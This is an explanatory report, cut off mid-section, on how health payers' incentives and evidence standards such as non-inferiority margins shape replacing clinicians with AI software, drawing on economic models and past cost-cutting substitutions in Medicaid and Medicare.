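# Payer incentives and evidence standards for replacing clinical care with AI

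## Who pays for care, and how a cheaper replacement is judged

In rich countries, patients pay directly for only a small part of their medical care. Most of the money comes from payers, which are organisations that fund care for a group of people, such as government insurance programmes, private insurers, employers and national health services. Much of this money buys the time of doctors, nurses and therapists. Software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of their work, such as reading eye scans, leading people through exercises for depression and calculating insulin doses.

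A payer can fund AI software as an addition to existing care or as a substitute for a clinician. Substitution offers most of the possible savings, but it also puts patients at risk because the software may do the job less well. The balance between savings and risk depends partly on what the payer is accountable for and partly on how much evidence is required before the software replaces the clinician.

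### Payers and how they pay

The federal government is the largest payer for health care in the United States. Its Medicare programme insures people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Medicaid, which the states run with federal help, insures people on low incomes. The federal agency CMS runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, and it answers to Congress for the care its members get and the tax money it spends. Most people stay in Medicare until they die, so if poor care causes a stroke eight years later, Medicare usually still pays to treat it.

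A private insurer collects premiums and pays claims out of them. It answers to its owners for what is left over, to its customers for the benefits in their contracts, and to state regulators. Its members often leave after a few years. Many large American employers pay for their staff's care out of company funds and hire an insurer only to process the bills. These self-insured employers owe their staff the benefits in the plan, and unlike an insurer, they also gain when the people they cover are well enough to work.

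England's National Health Service covers all residents and runs most of the hospitals. The government sets its budget, so spending more on one patient leaves less for others. A body called NICE advises the service on which treatments and technologies are worth their cost.

Payers use several methods to pay for care. Under fee-for-service, they pay for each visit, test or procedure. Under capitation, they pay a fixed amount per person per period, whatever care the person uses. Outcome-based payment makes some of the money depend on a measured result, such as a patient's blood pressure reaching a target. Fee-for-service still accounts for most US payments, according to *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a report on a May 2026 workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US nonprofit that assesses health technology. ACCESS, an outcome-based Medicare scheme that began in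 July 2026, pays half the money upfront and withholds the rest until the results are known. Each method rewards or discourages the use of AI differently. Capitation also blurs the line between payer and provider, because a hospital group that accepts a fixed sum per patient keeps whatever it does not spend, as an insurer would.

### Authorization, coverage and price

A product meant to replace clinicians on any scale normally has to pass three decisions. The first is authorization, in which a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether the maker may market the product as a medical device. The FDA judges whether the device is safe and effective enough for its stated use. The second is coverage, in which a payer decides whether the service is worth buying for its members. A device can be safe and work as labeled but still add nothing that a payer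 needs.

Payers have traditionally based fees on the clinician's time and effort and on the expenses of running a practice, as PHTI points out. Those are poor guides to pricing software, because each additional use costs almost nothing.

A product can enter a pilot tied to a Medicare payment scheme before the FDA has authorized it. In August 2026, Cadence, a company that manages chronic disease remotely, announced that the FDA had chosen its blood pressure software, HypertensionOS, for TEMPO, a pilot the agency launched in connection with ACCESS (Cadence, 2026). The company says that selection is not clearance and that the FDA has not evaluated how effective the software is for the uses in the pilot.

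A billing code gives a payer a way to record a service and pay for it, but does not oblige the payer to cover it. The American Medical Association (AMA), a doctors' organisation, maintains the codes with which US clinicians bill. There was one code for an AI service in 2021, and the AMA's panel has now accepted 43, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Most AI services are first given a temporary code, which requires less evidence than a permanent one and exists partly so that evidence can accumulate.

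### Who changes the dose

High blood pressure is a useful case to follow. The drugs are mostly cheap and they work, yet fewer than one in four American adults with the condition have it under control. PHTI sets out three versions of the care:

| | Who watches the readings | Who decides on a drug change |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The patient, who brings them to a visit | The clinician, at the visit |
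| Assistive AI | Software, between visits | The clinician, who approves or rejects the software's draft |
| Autonomous AI | Software, continuously | Software, which sends the new dose to the patient |

With assistive AI, a clinician still has to review every change, so the number of patients one clinician can handle limits the saving. Autonomous AI removes both that limit and the clinician's check. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) cites randomised trials of tools that leave the decision with a clinician as part of a growing case for more autonomous ones. That inference is weak because these trials measure the tool together with a clinician who can overrule it, and they don't show how many bad suggestions the clinicians caught.

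The same document divides autonomy more finely. Under supervised autonomy, AI tells patients to change their dose by an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only if a safety threshold is crossed. Under full autonomy, AI starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician overseeing it, which PHTI called hypothetical in February 2026. In June, Tech Times' *ARPA-H Funds First FDA-Authorized AI Agent to Manage Heart Care* (2026) reported that a US government research agency was funding the development of a planned agent that would adjust heart medication. Software that changes doses itself can already be sold for diabetes. Pennic's *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (2026) reported that in September the FDA cleared MODI, an app that delivers insulin dose adjustments directly to people with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. MODI looks closer to supervised than to full autonomy, because adjusting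 a dose is a smaller step than starting a drug.

The meaning of "autonomous" needs checking each time the word appears, because software described that way may still require a doctor's review. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of billing codes for AI, classes software as "autonomous" at Level I even though a doctor must accept or reject each recommendation. PHTI would call that software assistive or, on its finer scale, semi-autonomous. In a Utah pilot, the state waived its rules so that a chatbot called Doctronic could renew prescriptions. PHTI described the renewals as happening without any human involvement, but ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) found in July that doctors were reviewing every order in the programme's first phase.

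### What "as good as" has to mean

A maker of blood pressure software might tell a payer that its product is as good as a clinician. That claim has no definite meaning until the maker specifies which care the product is being compared with, how and over what period the results are measured, and how large a difference still counts as "as good."

Participants in PHTI's earlier workshop felt strongly that the comparator, the care an AI product is measured against, should be the care people really get today. Only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend, and for some the realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot is an unskilled therapist or nothing. In a county with no therapists, requiring software to match a good one leaves people without help. However, the participants included developers and investors, who gain from a weaker comparator, as well as insurers and health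 systems. The argument works when a payer is adding care that was missing. But a payer that means to withdraw a therapist has to compare the software with that therapist, and a trial in which software beats a waiting list doesn't justify the replacement.

Patients care about strokes and heart attacks, but those take years to appear, so trials of blood pressure treatment often measure blood pressure itself as a surrogate outcome. This surrogate is well supported. Steinzor (2026), in *BP-Lowering Drugs Cut CV Events Even at Low Cardiovascular Risk*, reports a pooled analysis of 51 randomised trials with 357,440 participants. Each 5 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) was associated with a 10% lower risk of a major cardiovascular event, for people at high and low risk alike. The absolute benefit was much larger for people at high risk. Doctors would have to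 treat 38 people in the highest-risk tenth for five years to prevent one event, compared with 255 in the lowest-risk tenth.

Even a good surrogate can mislead about a particular treatment. ALLHAT, a large trial of blood pressure drugs, compared doxazosin with an older drug, chlorthalidone. After two years, 54% of the doxazosin group and 61% of the chlorthalidone group had reached the blood pressure goal, according to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors. But the doxazosin group had 25% more major cardiovascular events and twice the risk of heart failure, and the investigators stopped that comparison early, though deaths did not differ significantly. Systolic pressure was about 3 mm Hg higher on doxazosin. Based on the ratio in the pooled analysis, that difference should produce only 6 or 7% more events, so most of the harm came from effects that the pressure readings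 did not capture. Software that picks drugs to hit a pressure target could miss the same kind of harm.

Process measures are even further from what patients feel. PHTI's participants wanted benchmarks based on clinical outcomes, but the examples listed for blood pressure include the accuracy of dose changes and how often medication lists are reconciled. These describe how care was delivered but don't establish that patients are better off.

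Follow-up has to be long enough for harm to show. In the pooled analysis, median follow-up was 4.2 years. One pilot of autonomous AI coaching for blood pressure, which PHTI cites, lasted 24 weeks and had no comparison group. Even with one, a trial that short could reveal little about strokes and heart attacks. The median participant in the pooled trials had a 12.3% predicted risk of a major event over five years, or roughly 1.1% over 24 weeks. With 500 people in each group, the expected number of events would be five or six per group. If the software left blood pressure 5 mm Hg higher than the clinician did, the expected difference between the groups would be about half an event.

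### The margin, and a worked example

No trial can prove that two treatments are exactly equal, so researchers who want to show that a new one is "not worse" decide in advance the largest loss of effect they will accept, called the non-inferiority margin. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) sets out when drug makers may rely on this design, usually because a superiority trial is not an option.

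For example, clinicians often track depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question form scored from 0 to 27, where higher is worse. Let *d* be the average score after treatment by software minus the average after treatment by a therapist. With a margin of 2 points, the software passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for *d* lies below 2.

Suppose the trial finds that *d* is 1, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.8. The software is non-inferior because the upper end is below 2, but it is also measurably worse than the therapist because the lower end is above 0. A seller will naturally report the non-inferiority first.

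A bigger trial does not protect the payer here, because the added precision makes it easier for slightly worse software to pass. If scores have a standard deviation of 6 points (an assumption for the example), an interval that narrow takes about 430 people per group. With 100 per group, the same 1-point loss would have an interval from about −0.7 to 2.7, and the software would fail. Passing the software in the bigger trial is correct under the rule, since the loss really is smaller than 2 points. Careless conduct can also help the software pass, because the two groups' results look more alike if patients in the therapist group skip sessions or patients in the software group also see a therapist.

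The verdict therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of a 2-point margin. The margin has to be smaller than the therapist's advantage over no treatment, or a useless product could pass. If therapy beats no treatment by 3 points, a margin of 2 allows the software to lose up to two thirds of that benefit. A draft guideline from EMA, the European medicines regulator, accordingly lists efficacy over a notional placebo separately from non-inferiority to an active treatment.

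Whether patients can feel the difference also matters, but there is little evidence on this. *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* found only two primary studies, both British, that used patients' own reports of improvement to estimate the smallest PHQ-9 change that matters. The estimate was 3.7 points in one and between 1.7 and 2.4 in the other. A 2-point margin is well below the first estimate, but by the second it is about the size of a loss patients would notice.

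An individual's score is far noisier than a group's average. Across 48 studies and 44,085 people, one person's PHQ-9 score has to change by about 6 points to exceed measurement error, according to Lady Davis Institute's *LDI Paper of the Month July 2026* (2026). An average worsening of 1 point over hundreds of patients can therefore be real even if no clinician could detect it in any one of them. The same average could also mean that every patient is 1 point worse, or that one in ten is 10 points worse and the rest are unchanged.

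A payer with a fixed budget might still knowingly choose the software if the savings paid for treating enough other people. But a payer told only that the software is "not worse" does not know there is a loss to weigh against those savings. Payers also have less guidance on non-inferiority margins than regulators do. A review by the consultancy YHEC (2021) found little published guidance on non-inferiority from the bodies that advise payers, apart from Germany's IQWiG.

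The loss can also build up. Suppose the software replaces the therapist as the normal treatment. A cheaper product is then tested against the software, scores 1 point worse and passes. A third product does the same against the second. Each product met the 2-point margin in its own trial, but patients now score 3 points worse than they did with the therapist. If each trial had the interval in the example, the interval for the total loss would run from about 1.6 to 4.4 points, and the third product would fail a direct test against the therapist. Statisticians call this drift "biocreep". The FDA's 510(k) route, which clears a device for being substantially equivalent to one already on the market, can produce similar chains of comparisons.

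Quality drifts downward only if several products in a row are each worse than what they replace, and each becomes the standard for the next. A product that passes a non-inferiority trial may just as well be better than the one before. A payer can prevent drift by requiring every new product to be compared with the original care, or by measuring the non-inferiority margin from that care. This is easiest to arrange at the first replacement, while the service still employs therapists to compare with.

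## Economic theory: when a payer gains from lower quality

A payer that replaces a therapist with slightly worse software saves money immediately. It bears the loss only if the harm later raises its own bills, or if somebody notices and holds it responsible. Economists worked out most of the relevant theory between 1986 and 2011, writing about hospitals, prisons, schools and insurers rather than AI. Their reasoning applies wherever a buyer pays for a service whose quality is hard to check.

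### Quality that a contract cannot specify

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) studied when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor, using prisons as their main case. The contract sets a price and a basic service, but it can't cover every situation. Whoever runs the service can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality. Both sides can see what happens to quality, but neither can prove it in court, so they can't make payment depend on it.

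In the model, incentives depend on who has to approve a change. A contractor can cut costs without approval, but it has to negotiate to get paid for better quality, and the two sides then split the gain equally. A public employee needs approval for either kind of change and gets at most half of the benefit, after subtracting any damage to quality.

Suppose a change takes $50 worth of effort, saves $100 and does $60 of damage, so society loses $10. The contractor makes the change because it gains $50, but the employee doesn't, because the employee would get at most half of the $40 left after damage. If the damage is only $10, the change is worth making. The contractor still makes it, but the employee still doesn't, because the employee would get at most $45 for $50 of effort. In the paper's notation, effort *e* saves *c*(*e*) and does *b*(*e*) of damage. Society does best where *c*′(*e*) −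 *b*′(*e*) = 1, which means the last dollar of effort saves one dollar after subtracting the damage. The contractor ignores the damage and continues until *c*′(*e*) = 1.

The contractor is therefore always cheaper, but not always worse, because it usually also has the stronger reason to improve quality. Public provision does better when cost-cutting is very damaging and there is little to gain from new ideas.

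A company that manages blood pressure under contract could meet every written term while raising the threshold at which its software alerts a nurse. In this model, the company keeps the savings, and the payer and its members bear the harm. But a private insurer is also a contractor to the employers and governments that hire it, and it too can save money by lowering quality while meeting the terms of its contracts.

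Hart and colleagues leave the question open for health care, where both the gains from innovation and the damage from cost-cutting are large, and conclude that it needs a much more detailed model. They note that a weapons contract can limit the damage from cost-cutting by requiring a set level of performance. The quality of software may likewise be easier to specify in a contract than the quality of a therapist's work, because a buyer can run the software on test cases and log its decisions.

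### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how paying for results, an obvious remedy, can backfire. In its model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer sees only noisy measures of some of them. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus tied to each measure. The worker's burden depends on total attention, so a larger bonus for one task draws attention away from the others.

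The harder it is to measure a worker's other tasks, the less an employer should pay for performance on the one it can measure. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage, even when one task can be measured well. One example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or clear speech. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave her geography students answers to the state tests to improve her performance rating.

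If a payer rewards a company for each patient who reaches a blood pressure target, the company has reason to spend its engineers' time on getting patients to the target, and much less reason to look for dizziness or falls. The doxazosin trial shows that blood pressure readings can fail to reveal substantial harm.

A flat fee works only if the provider does a decent job without a bonus. Many teachers and nurses will, but a software company may simply cut costs, as in the prison model. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, giving the measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. A payer could then pay a software company by results for adjusting doses, while a salaried nurse looks after everything else. This is a good argument for partial substitution if the tasks can be separated, but they may overlap, since a nurse who takes a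 blood pressure reading may also notice that the patient has lost weight.

The model fits software imperfectly. A program can check for dizziness and adjust a dose at the same time without fatigue, but the company has limited money and staff to build and test each function.

### Fixed payments and payments by cost

In 1983 Medicare switched from reimbursing hospitals' costs to paying them a fixed amount per admission, based on the diagnosis. *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (Ellis and McGuire, 1986) models this change with a doctor who decides how much care a patient gets and cares about both the patient's benefit and the hospital's profit. The key number is α, the value the doctor puts on a dollar of patient benefit relative to a dollar of hospital profit. At α = 1 the doctor weighs them equally.

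When the payer reimburses costs, care has no effect on profit, and the doctor keeps treating the patient until more care would not help. Under a fixed payment, the cost of every extra day comes out of the hospital's profit, so the doctor stops when α times the benefit of more care equals its cost. Suppose time in hospital is worth $1,000 a day to the patient at first, this value falls steadily by $100 a day, and each day costs $400.

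| How the payer pays | Weight on the patient (α) | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Reimburses all costs | Any above zero | 10 days |
| Fixed amount | 1 | 6 days, the efficient stay |
| Fixed amount | 0.5 | 2 days |
| Smaller fixed amount plus half of costs | 0.5 | 6 days |

The last row shows the mixed payment that Ellis and McGuire recommend. In general, the payer should reimburse a share 1 − α of costs, which exactly offsets the doctor's bias. Mixed payment also gives hospitals less reason to turn away expensive patients.

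If software lowered the cost of a day's care from $400 to $100 with no loss of quality, the efficient amount would rise to 9 days, and the doctor who gives patients half weight would provide 8. The shortfall would drop from four days to one because withholding a day of care would save less money. The danger would then lie in the choice between software and a clinician. Under a fixed payment, a decision-maker with α = 0.5 would accept software that saves $1,000 even if it does up to $2,000 of harm.

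These conclusions depend on α, and the model doesn't specify its value. The model also assumes that patients accept whatever the doctor prescribes. Ellis and McGuire cite a Seattle health plan with about 40% fewer hospital admissions and 25% lower spending than fully insured fee-for-service care. Those figures suggest that payment has a large effect on the amount of care, but they don't measure how many of the missing admissions would have helped patients.

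### Members who leave before the harm arrives

Even an insurer that measures quality perfectly can profit from harm that occurs years later. Suppose software saves $1,000 per patient but causes 10% of patients to need a $15,000 hospital stay three annual renewals later. The expected cost of those stays is $1,500 per patient, so the health system loses $500 per patient. An insurer that keeps 80% of its members at each renewal will still cover 0.8³, or 51.2%, of them by then. It expects to pay $768 of the $1,500, so it gains $232 per patient.

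This is profitable because of the delay. If the hospital stays came after one renewal, the insurer would expect to pay $1,200 and would lose $200. With a three-year delay, the software would be profitable unless the insurer kept at least about 87% of its members each year. Medicare would bear nearly all of the cost of the harm, because few of its members leave. The example also falls outside Hart and colleagues' base case, because they assume that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves.

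If members who leave join similar insurers, the remaining $732 falls on those insurers, which inherit patients harmed by their rivals' software. When every insurer buys the software, each gains $232 per patient from its own purchase but bears $732 in costs from its rivals' purchases, a net loss of $500. An insurer that refuses alone still bears the $732 but gives up the $232, so it loses more than the others. These sums count only hospital bills, and no one's accounts include what the patient suffers.

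*Unhealthy Insurance Markets* (Cebul, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2008) gives the general version of the argument, using an insurer that can spend money now to reduce a member's later medical costs. For society, the last dollar spent should bring a yearly saving equal to the interest rate. The insurer needs a yearly saving equal to the interest rate plus the rate at which members leave. If interest is 3% and a fifth of members leave each year, the insurer stops investing once another $1,000 would save less than $230 a year, although society would benefit from more investment until another $1,000 saved only $30 a year.

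Cebul, Rebitzer and colleagues blame much of the turnover on how hard it is to shop for insurance. Similar policies sell at different prices, and employers switch when they happen to find a cheaper one. Their working paper attributes about 64% of employer-group turnover at the average insurer to this difficulty, which would mean it nearly triples the number of departures. The abstract of the published version (2011) instead describes a 64% increase, which is a much smaller effect. The working paper's formula gives a share, so the abstract's wording looks like a mistake. Either way, the estimate covers employers who buy full insurance, not those who insure themselves, and uses price data from 1997.

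More recent figures support the assumption of 80% retention. Fang, Frean and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Disenrollment and Reenrollment Within US Commercial Health Insurance Plans, 2006-2018*, followed three million members of Anthem, a large insurer that employed one of the researchers. Each year 21.5% left, but about a third of leavers came back within five years. The researchers conclude, correctly, that insurers have more reason to invest in members' health than the departures suggest. But too few members return to reverse the example. After three years, 15% of leavers had returned. Counting them would raise the insurer's expected bill to at most $878, and it would still gain about $120.

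Members leave sooner in other markets. The median member of California's public marketplace for individual insurance stayed 14 months, according to *Assessment of Churn in Coverage Among California's Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollees* (Wolf, Slosar and Menashe, 2022). An insurer there would have lost more than half its members well before the third renewal.

### When a loss of quality is worth accepting

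A payer that saves money by using a slightly worse treatment can still leave patients as a group better off if the savings pay for care that does more good. Health economists measure these health gains and losses in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. If software saves $1,000 per patient and each patient loses 0.02 QALY, about a week of full health, it saves $50,000 per QALY lost.

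Suppose a health service with a fixed budget uses this software for 1,000 patients, saving $1 million but losing 20 QALYs. If the service can gain a QALY elsewhere for $25,000, the savings buy 40 QALYs and the population gains 20 overall. If a QALY elsewhere costs $100,000, the savings buy only 10 and the population loses 10 overall.

Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Much cheaper, almost as good*, called such treatments "decrementally cost-effective" and used a stricter threshold of at least $100,000 saved per QALY lost, which the example above would fail. They searched the cost-effectiveness literature from 2002 to 2007 and found that only 9 of 2,128 comparisons met it. One was watchful waiting instead of surgery for groin hernias. Losses among the nine ranged from about eight hours to a week of full health per patient.

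Cheaper, slightly worse treatments may be rare partly because few researchers look for them. A 2004 article, *New and Dis-Improved*, observed that clinical research concentrates almost entirely on treatments that improve quality or leave it unchanged. Buyers' rules also discourage them. In *Caveat emptor NICE*, Dowie, Kaltoft and colleagues (2015) complain that NICE's remit requires proof of clinical effectiveness before anyone considers price, which shuts out these treatments. There has been at least one apparent exception. In 2002 NICE recommended vinorelbine as an option for advanced breast cancer, although the only British economic analysis had found it slightly inferior to the alternatives and much cheaper, according to *Considering patient perspectives in economic evaluations of health interventions*.

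Dowie and colleagues think that a health service should apply the same price per QALY to losses as to gains. They answer the objection that patients have a right to the care they already receive by arguing that people who have not yet fallen ill have no such right and, not knowing which disease they will get, should want the budget to produce as much health as possible.

A harder objection is that the savings may never buy any health. Dowie and colleagues answer that nobody can trace which services lose money when NICE approves an expensive drug, so it's unfair to require proof of where the money goes only for cheaper treatments. This reply is reasonable for England, where the savings stay within a fixed health budget. It is much weaker for an American insurer, which can pass the money to its owners, or for a self-insured employer, which can spend it on anything. Lower premiums or higher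 wages would benefit members but wouldn't restore the QALYs they lost.

People may also demand more to give up care than they would pay to gain it. *A systematic review of the willingness-to-accept and willingness-to-pay disparities* (Wang, Yan and Li, 2025) found a median ratio of the first amount to the second of 1.61 across 28 articles. One explanation is loss aversion, which means people mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it. Another is that income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for. When researchers asked Dutch adults about replacing anaesthesiologists with physician assistants, who are cheaper, the ratio was 3.55. If society pays $50,000 for a QALY gained, a ratio of 1.61 would require savings of about $80,000 for each QALY lost, and a ratio of 3.55 would require nearly $180,000.

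These ratios come mostly from surveys about hypothetical payments, and some are very unreliable. The highest, 29.19, comes from a Nigerian study of 104 patients in which fewer than 5% answered the question about giving up care. In a survey of 662 Madrid patients, *Gaining or losing* reports an average ratio of 1.66 but a median of 1, so the typical respondent wanted about as much money to give up care as they would pay to get it. The gap was wider among patients with the greatest health needs. Dowie and colleagues argue that public policy should ignore patients' stronger feelings about losses, since the people who would gain from the savings matter equally. But if the sickest patients have the most to lose from a substitution, their higher price may reflect sound judgement as well as loss aversion.

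### What holds payers and providers back

Competition may fail to punish a payer that lowers quality. In Hart and colleagues' model, private suppliers behave perfectly when customers can judge quality and choose freely, but Hart and colleagues think this assumption is probably wrong for health. Members can tell whether an app is pleasant to use, but not whether it has raised their risk of a stroke from 3% to 4%. Ellis and McGuire add that a good reputation can be a disadvantage under fixed payments, because it attracts patients who are expensive to treat. Price competition also encourages switching, which shortens the time over which an insurer cares about its members' health.

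The threat of lawsuits is another check. Ellis and McGuire expect it to prevent extreme negligence, but they think careful hospitals could still cut care below an acceptable level. Small average harms are especially hard to take to court. If software raises the hospitalization rate from 20% to 30%, no individual patient can easily prove that a clinician would have kept them out of the hospital.

Fee-for-service payment may slow substitution the most, because clinics that adopt the software lose the fee for every visit it replaces. In its July 2026 report, PHTI reviews the main payment methods and finds none suited to AI. The table lists PHTI's objections alongside the models' implications for quality.

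| Payment method | What it rewards | PHTI's objection | Risk to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | More visits and procedures | Overuse and higher costs, not necessarily with better outcomes | Too much care of little value |
| Capitation | Lower spending per patient | Too little reason to adopt AI; hard to credit savings to one tool | Too little care, if profit outweighs patients |
| Pay-for-performance | Meeting quality or cost targets | Too little reason to adopt AI | Neglect of whatever the targets leave out |

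Under fee-for-service, cheap AI can raise total spending. A clinician who sees two patients an hour at $100 each costs payers $200 an hour. If AI shortens visits from 30 minutes to 20 and the fee stays the same, the clinician can see three patients an hour, and payers owe $300. The third patient may well have needed the visit, but the payer has saved nothing. Autonomous AI with its own billing code isn't limited by a clinician's time, so it can deliver almost unlimited billable care at very little cost. PHTI therefore wants prices to fall as use grows, and wants payers to withhold part of the payment until results are in, as Medicare's ACCESS scheme already does. It concedes that if fees fall too low, providers may avoid the technology.

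PHTI's complaint about capitation is more surprising, since capitated groups keep what they save. But a group has to retrain staff and buy licences before it sees any return. Most groups also have contracts with several payers that pay in different ways, so a change in one payer's contract covers only some patients, and redesigning care for only those patients is impractical. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations with contracts that reward them for controlling the total cost of care. Only a third had adopted digital tools for opioid use disorder, and those used them alongside ordinary care, not in place of it. Opioid use disorder is a common chronic condition but may not be typical. The rest of PHTI's case comes from a closed workshop, so its warning about rising costs is a forecast by informed people, some of whom sell or invest in the technology.

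### Predictions and unknown quantities

The models make three testable predictions. The first is that insurers whose members leave quickly will accept worse software than Medicare does, particularly when the harm is slow to appear. The second is that quality will fall first in whatever contracts and bonuses don't cover. The third is that AI will mostly add to visits instead of replacing them where providers are paid a fee for each service.

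Theory can't predict the sizes of these effects, which determine who gains and who loses in the turnover example. If the software sends fewer than 6.7% of patients to hospital, it saves money for the whole system. Between 6.7% and 13%, the insurer gains but the system loses. Above 13%, the insurer loses too. To tell which case applies, a study must compare the software's patients with similar patients who kept their clinician. It must run for at least three years, because before then the software appears only to save money.

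## The record of earlier substitutions in staff, drugs and hospital days

Payers sought cheaper replacements long before AI, and researchers have measured how several of them affected patients. None of these cases involves software, but the studies quantify things the economic models leave open, such as how soon harm appears and whose budget pays for it.

### Three prescriptions a month

In the 1980s many US states tried to control drug spending by limiting what Medicaid would pay for each patient. Soumerai, Avorn and colleagues (1987), in *Payment Restrictions for Prescription Drugs under Medicaid*, counted 27 Medicaid programmes with such limits. For 11 months New Hampshire's programme paid for at most three prescriptions per patient per month, whatever illnesses the patient had. The state offered nothing in place of the drugs it stopped paying for, so the substitution was accidental, with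 more expensive care filling the gap.

In *Effects of a limit on Medicaid drug-reimbursement benefits* (1994), Soumerai's group measured the cap's effect on people with schizophrenia. They followed 268 patients for 14 months before the cap, the 11 months of the cap and 17 months afterwards, and compared them with 1,959 patients in New Jersey, where Medicaid had no cap. Use of psychiatric drugs fell immediately, by 15% to 49% depending on the type. Visits to community mental health centres rose by one or two per patient per month, and patients used far more emergency care and day treatment. Psychiatric hospital admissions didn't change. The extra mental health care cost $1,530 per patient, 17 times the roughly $90 that Medicaid saved on drugs.

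The evidence is strong for a study without randomisation. A gradual trend can't easily explain why drug use dropped when the cap began and recovered when it ended, and comparison with the New Jersey patients reduces the risk of mistaking a national change for a local one. But the study counts treatments and costs, so it doesn't show how much worse the patients felt.

Soumerai (2003), in *Unintended Outcomes of Medicaid Drug Cost-Containment Policies on the Chronically Mentally Ill*, reviewed the research on the New Hampshire cap and reported that it also increased nursing home admissions among elderly patients. This harm is harder to undo than an interruption in schizophrenia treatment, because someone who has given up their home may never return to it, even after the cap ends and they can refill their prescriptions.

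Despite these findings, the number of states with caps rose from 12 in 2001 to 20 in 2010, according to *Medicaid prescription limits*. The paper also found that under caps on the total number of prescriptions, patients used slightly less preventive medicine, such as drugs for high blood pressure or diabetes, but no less of the essential drugs that relieve symptoms. Patients seem to give up drugs when they can't feel the difference. The resulting strokes would come years later, when a private insurer might no longer cover the patient.

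A newer study found less dramatic harm but no savings. In Arkansas and Texas, a three-drug limit starts when a Medicaid member turns 21. *Association Between Medicaid Prescription Drug Limits and Access to Medications* (Geiger, Cohen and Sommers, 2021) compared 8,214 disabled young adults in those states with 19,832 in 15 states without caps, in the year before and the year after their 21st birthdays. The limit was associated with 19.6% fewer prescriptions and more hospital admissions, with roughly one extra person admitted per quarter for every 300 people.

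Medicaid's drug spending on these patients didn't fall, because the average price of a prescription rose by 13%. Patients probably used their three slots for their most expensive drugs. Some may have paid for the cheap ones themselves, in which case they lost fewer drugs than the Medicaid claims suggest. Total spending on drugs, hospital stays and emergency visits showed no clear change, but Geiger and colleagues had to leave out outpatient visits, which made up much of the extra care in New Hampshire. Their listed affiliations include Genentech, a drug maker with an interest in removing caps.

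### Fixed payments for hospital stays

Medicare's 1983 switch to a fixed payment per admission, which Ellis and McGuire modelled, was a far larger experiment. The new system slowed a sharp rise in costs, according to *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006), a summary of research by the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles. But Medicare made the switch nationwide at once, so the researchers had no unaffected hospitals for comparison.

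Researchers compared Medicare patients treated in 1981 and 1982 with patients treated in 1985 and 1986, using the records of 16,758 patients, half from each period, at 300 hospitals in five states. Every patient had heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a hip fracture or a stroke, and the researchers adjusted for how sick each one was on arrival.

Kahn, Keeler and colleagues (1990) reported in *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation* that hospital stays became 24% shorter and deaths in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%. Patients who leave earlier have less time to die in the hospital, so deaths within 180 days of admission are a fairer measure. Those hardly changed, going from 29.6% to 29.0%.

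With about 7,000 patients in each period, chance alone could shift the difference in death rates by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, so even this result is compatible with anything from two fewer deaths per 100 patients to almost one more.

The clearest harm was to patients' condition at discharge. The share of patients discharged while unstable rose by 3 percentage points, or 22%, and the number who went home unstable rose by 43%. Among unstable patients, 16% died within 90 days of discharge, compared with 10% of stable ones. If instability caused that entire gap, the new payments would have caused about two more deaths per 1,000 patients discharged (an extra 3% of patients unstable, times a 6-point difference in death rates). The true number is probably lower, because unstable patients were likely sicker to begin with. The study was much too small to detect an effect of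 this size in the overall death rate.

Draper and colleagues argue that the unstable discharges didn't outweigh other improvements in care, since overall mortality fell. That holds for the total, but hospital care had been improving before 1983 and might have saved more lives if hospitals had kept these patients longer. In *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation*, Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990) used time series and compared groups of patients and hospitals to try to separate the effect of the payment change from the existing trend. They concluded that fixed payment hadn't affected mortality but had made unstable discharges more likely.

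*The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments* (Cutler, 1993) compared hospitals whose average price rose under fixed payment with hospitals whose average price fell. Where prices fell, more of the deaths came in the hospital or soon after discharge, but the difference had disappeared one or two years after discharge. The simplest reading is that lower prices brought forward the deaths of people who had little time left. A study that measured only two-year survival would have missed this loss, so long follow-up isn't enough without a check of early results.

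Hospitals saved money partly by shifting costs to others. Among patients admitted from home, 4% more didn't return there on discharge, and another 1% had long nursing home stays. Families also had to look after more relatives who were still unwell, and the payment system didn't account for the time this took.

Still, hospitals cut patients' stays by almost a quarter without a detectable rise in deaths at six months. In Ellis and McGuire's terms, either the last days of the old stays did patients little good or doctors gave their patients' interests a lot of weight. A payer that hopes to repeat the result needs to know which explanation was right, but the RAND data can't show this.

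### A $50 injection in place of a $2,000 one

Doctors inject ranibizumab and bevacizumab, both made by Genentech, into the eye to treat the "wet" form of macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. A dose of ranibizumab cost about $2,000 and one of bevacizumab about $50, according to the National Eye Institute, a US government research agency. Bevacizumab was a cancer drug that wasn't authorized for use in the eye, but doctors began using it there while they waited for ranibizumab to reach the market. It soon became the more common treatment in the United States, without a large trial to support it. Genentech had little reason to pay for a trial that might destroy the market for its more expensive drug, so the institute funded one, called CATT.

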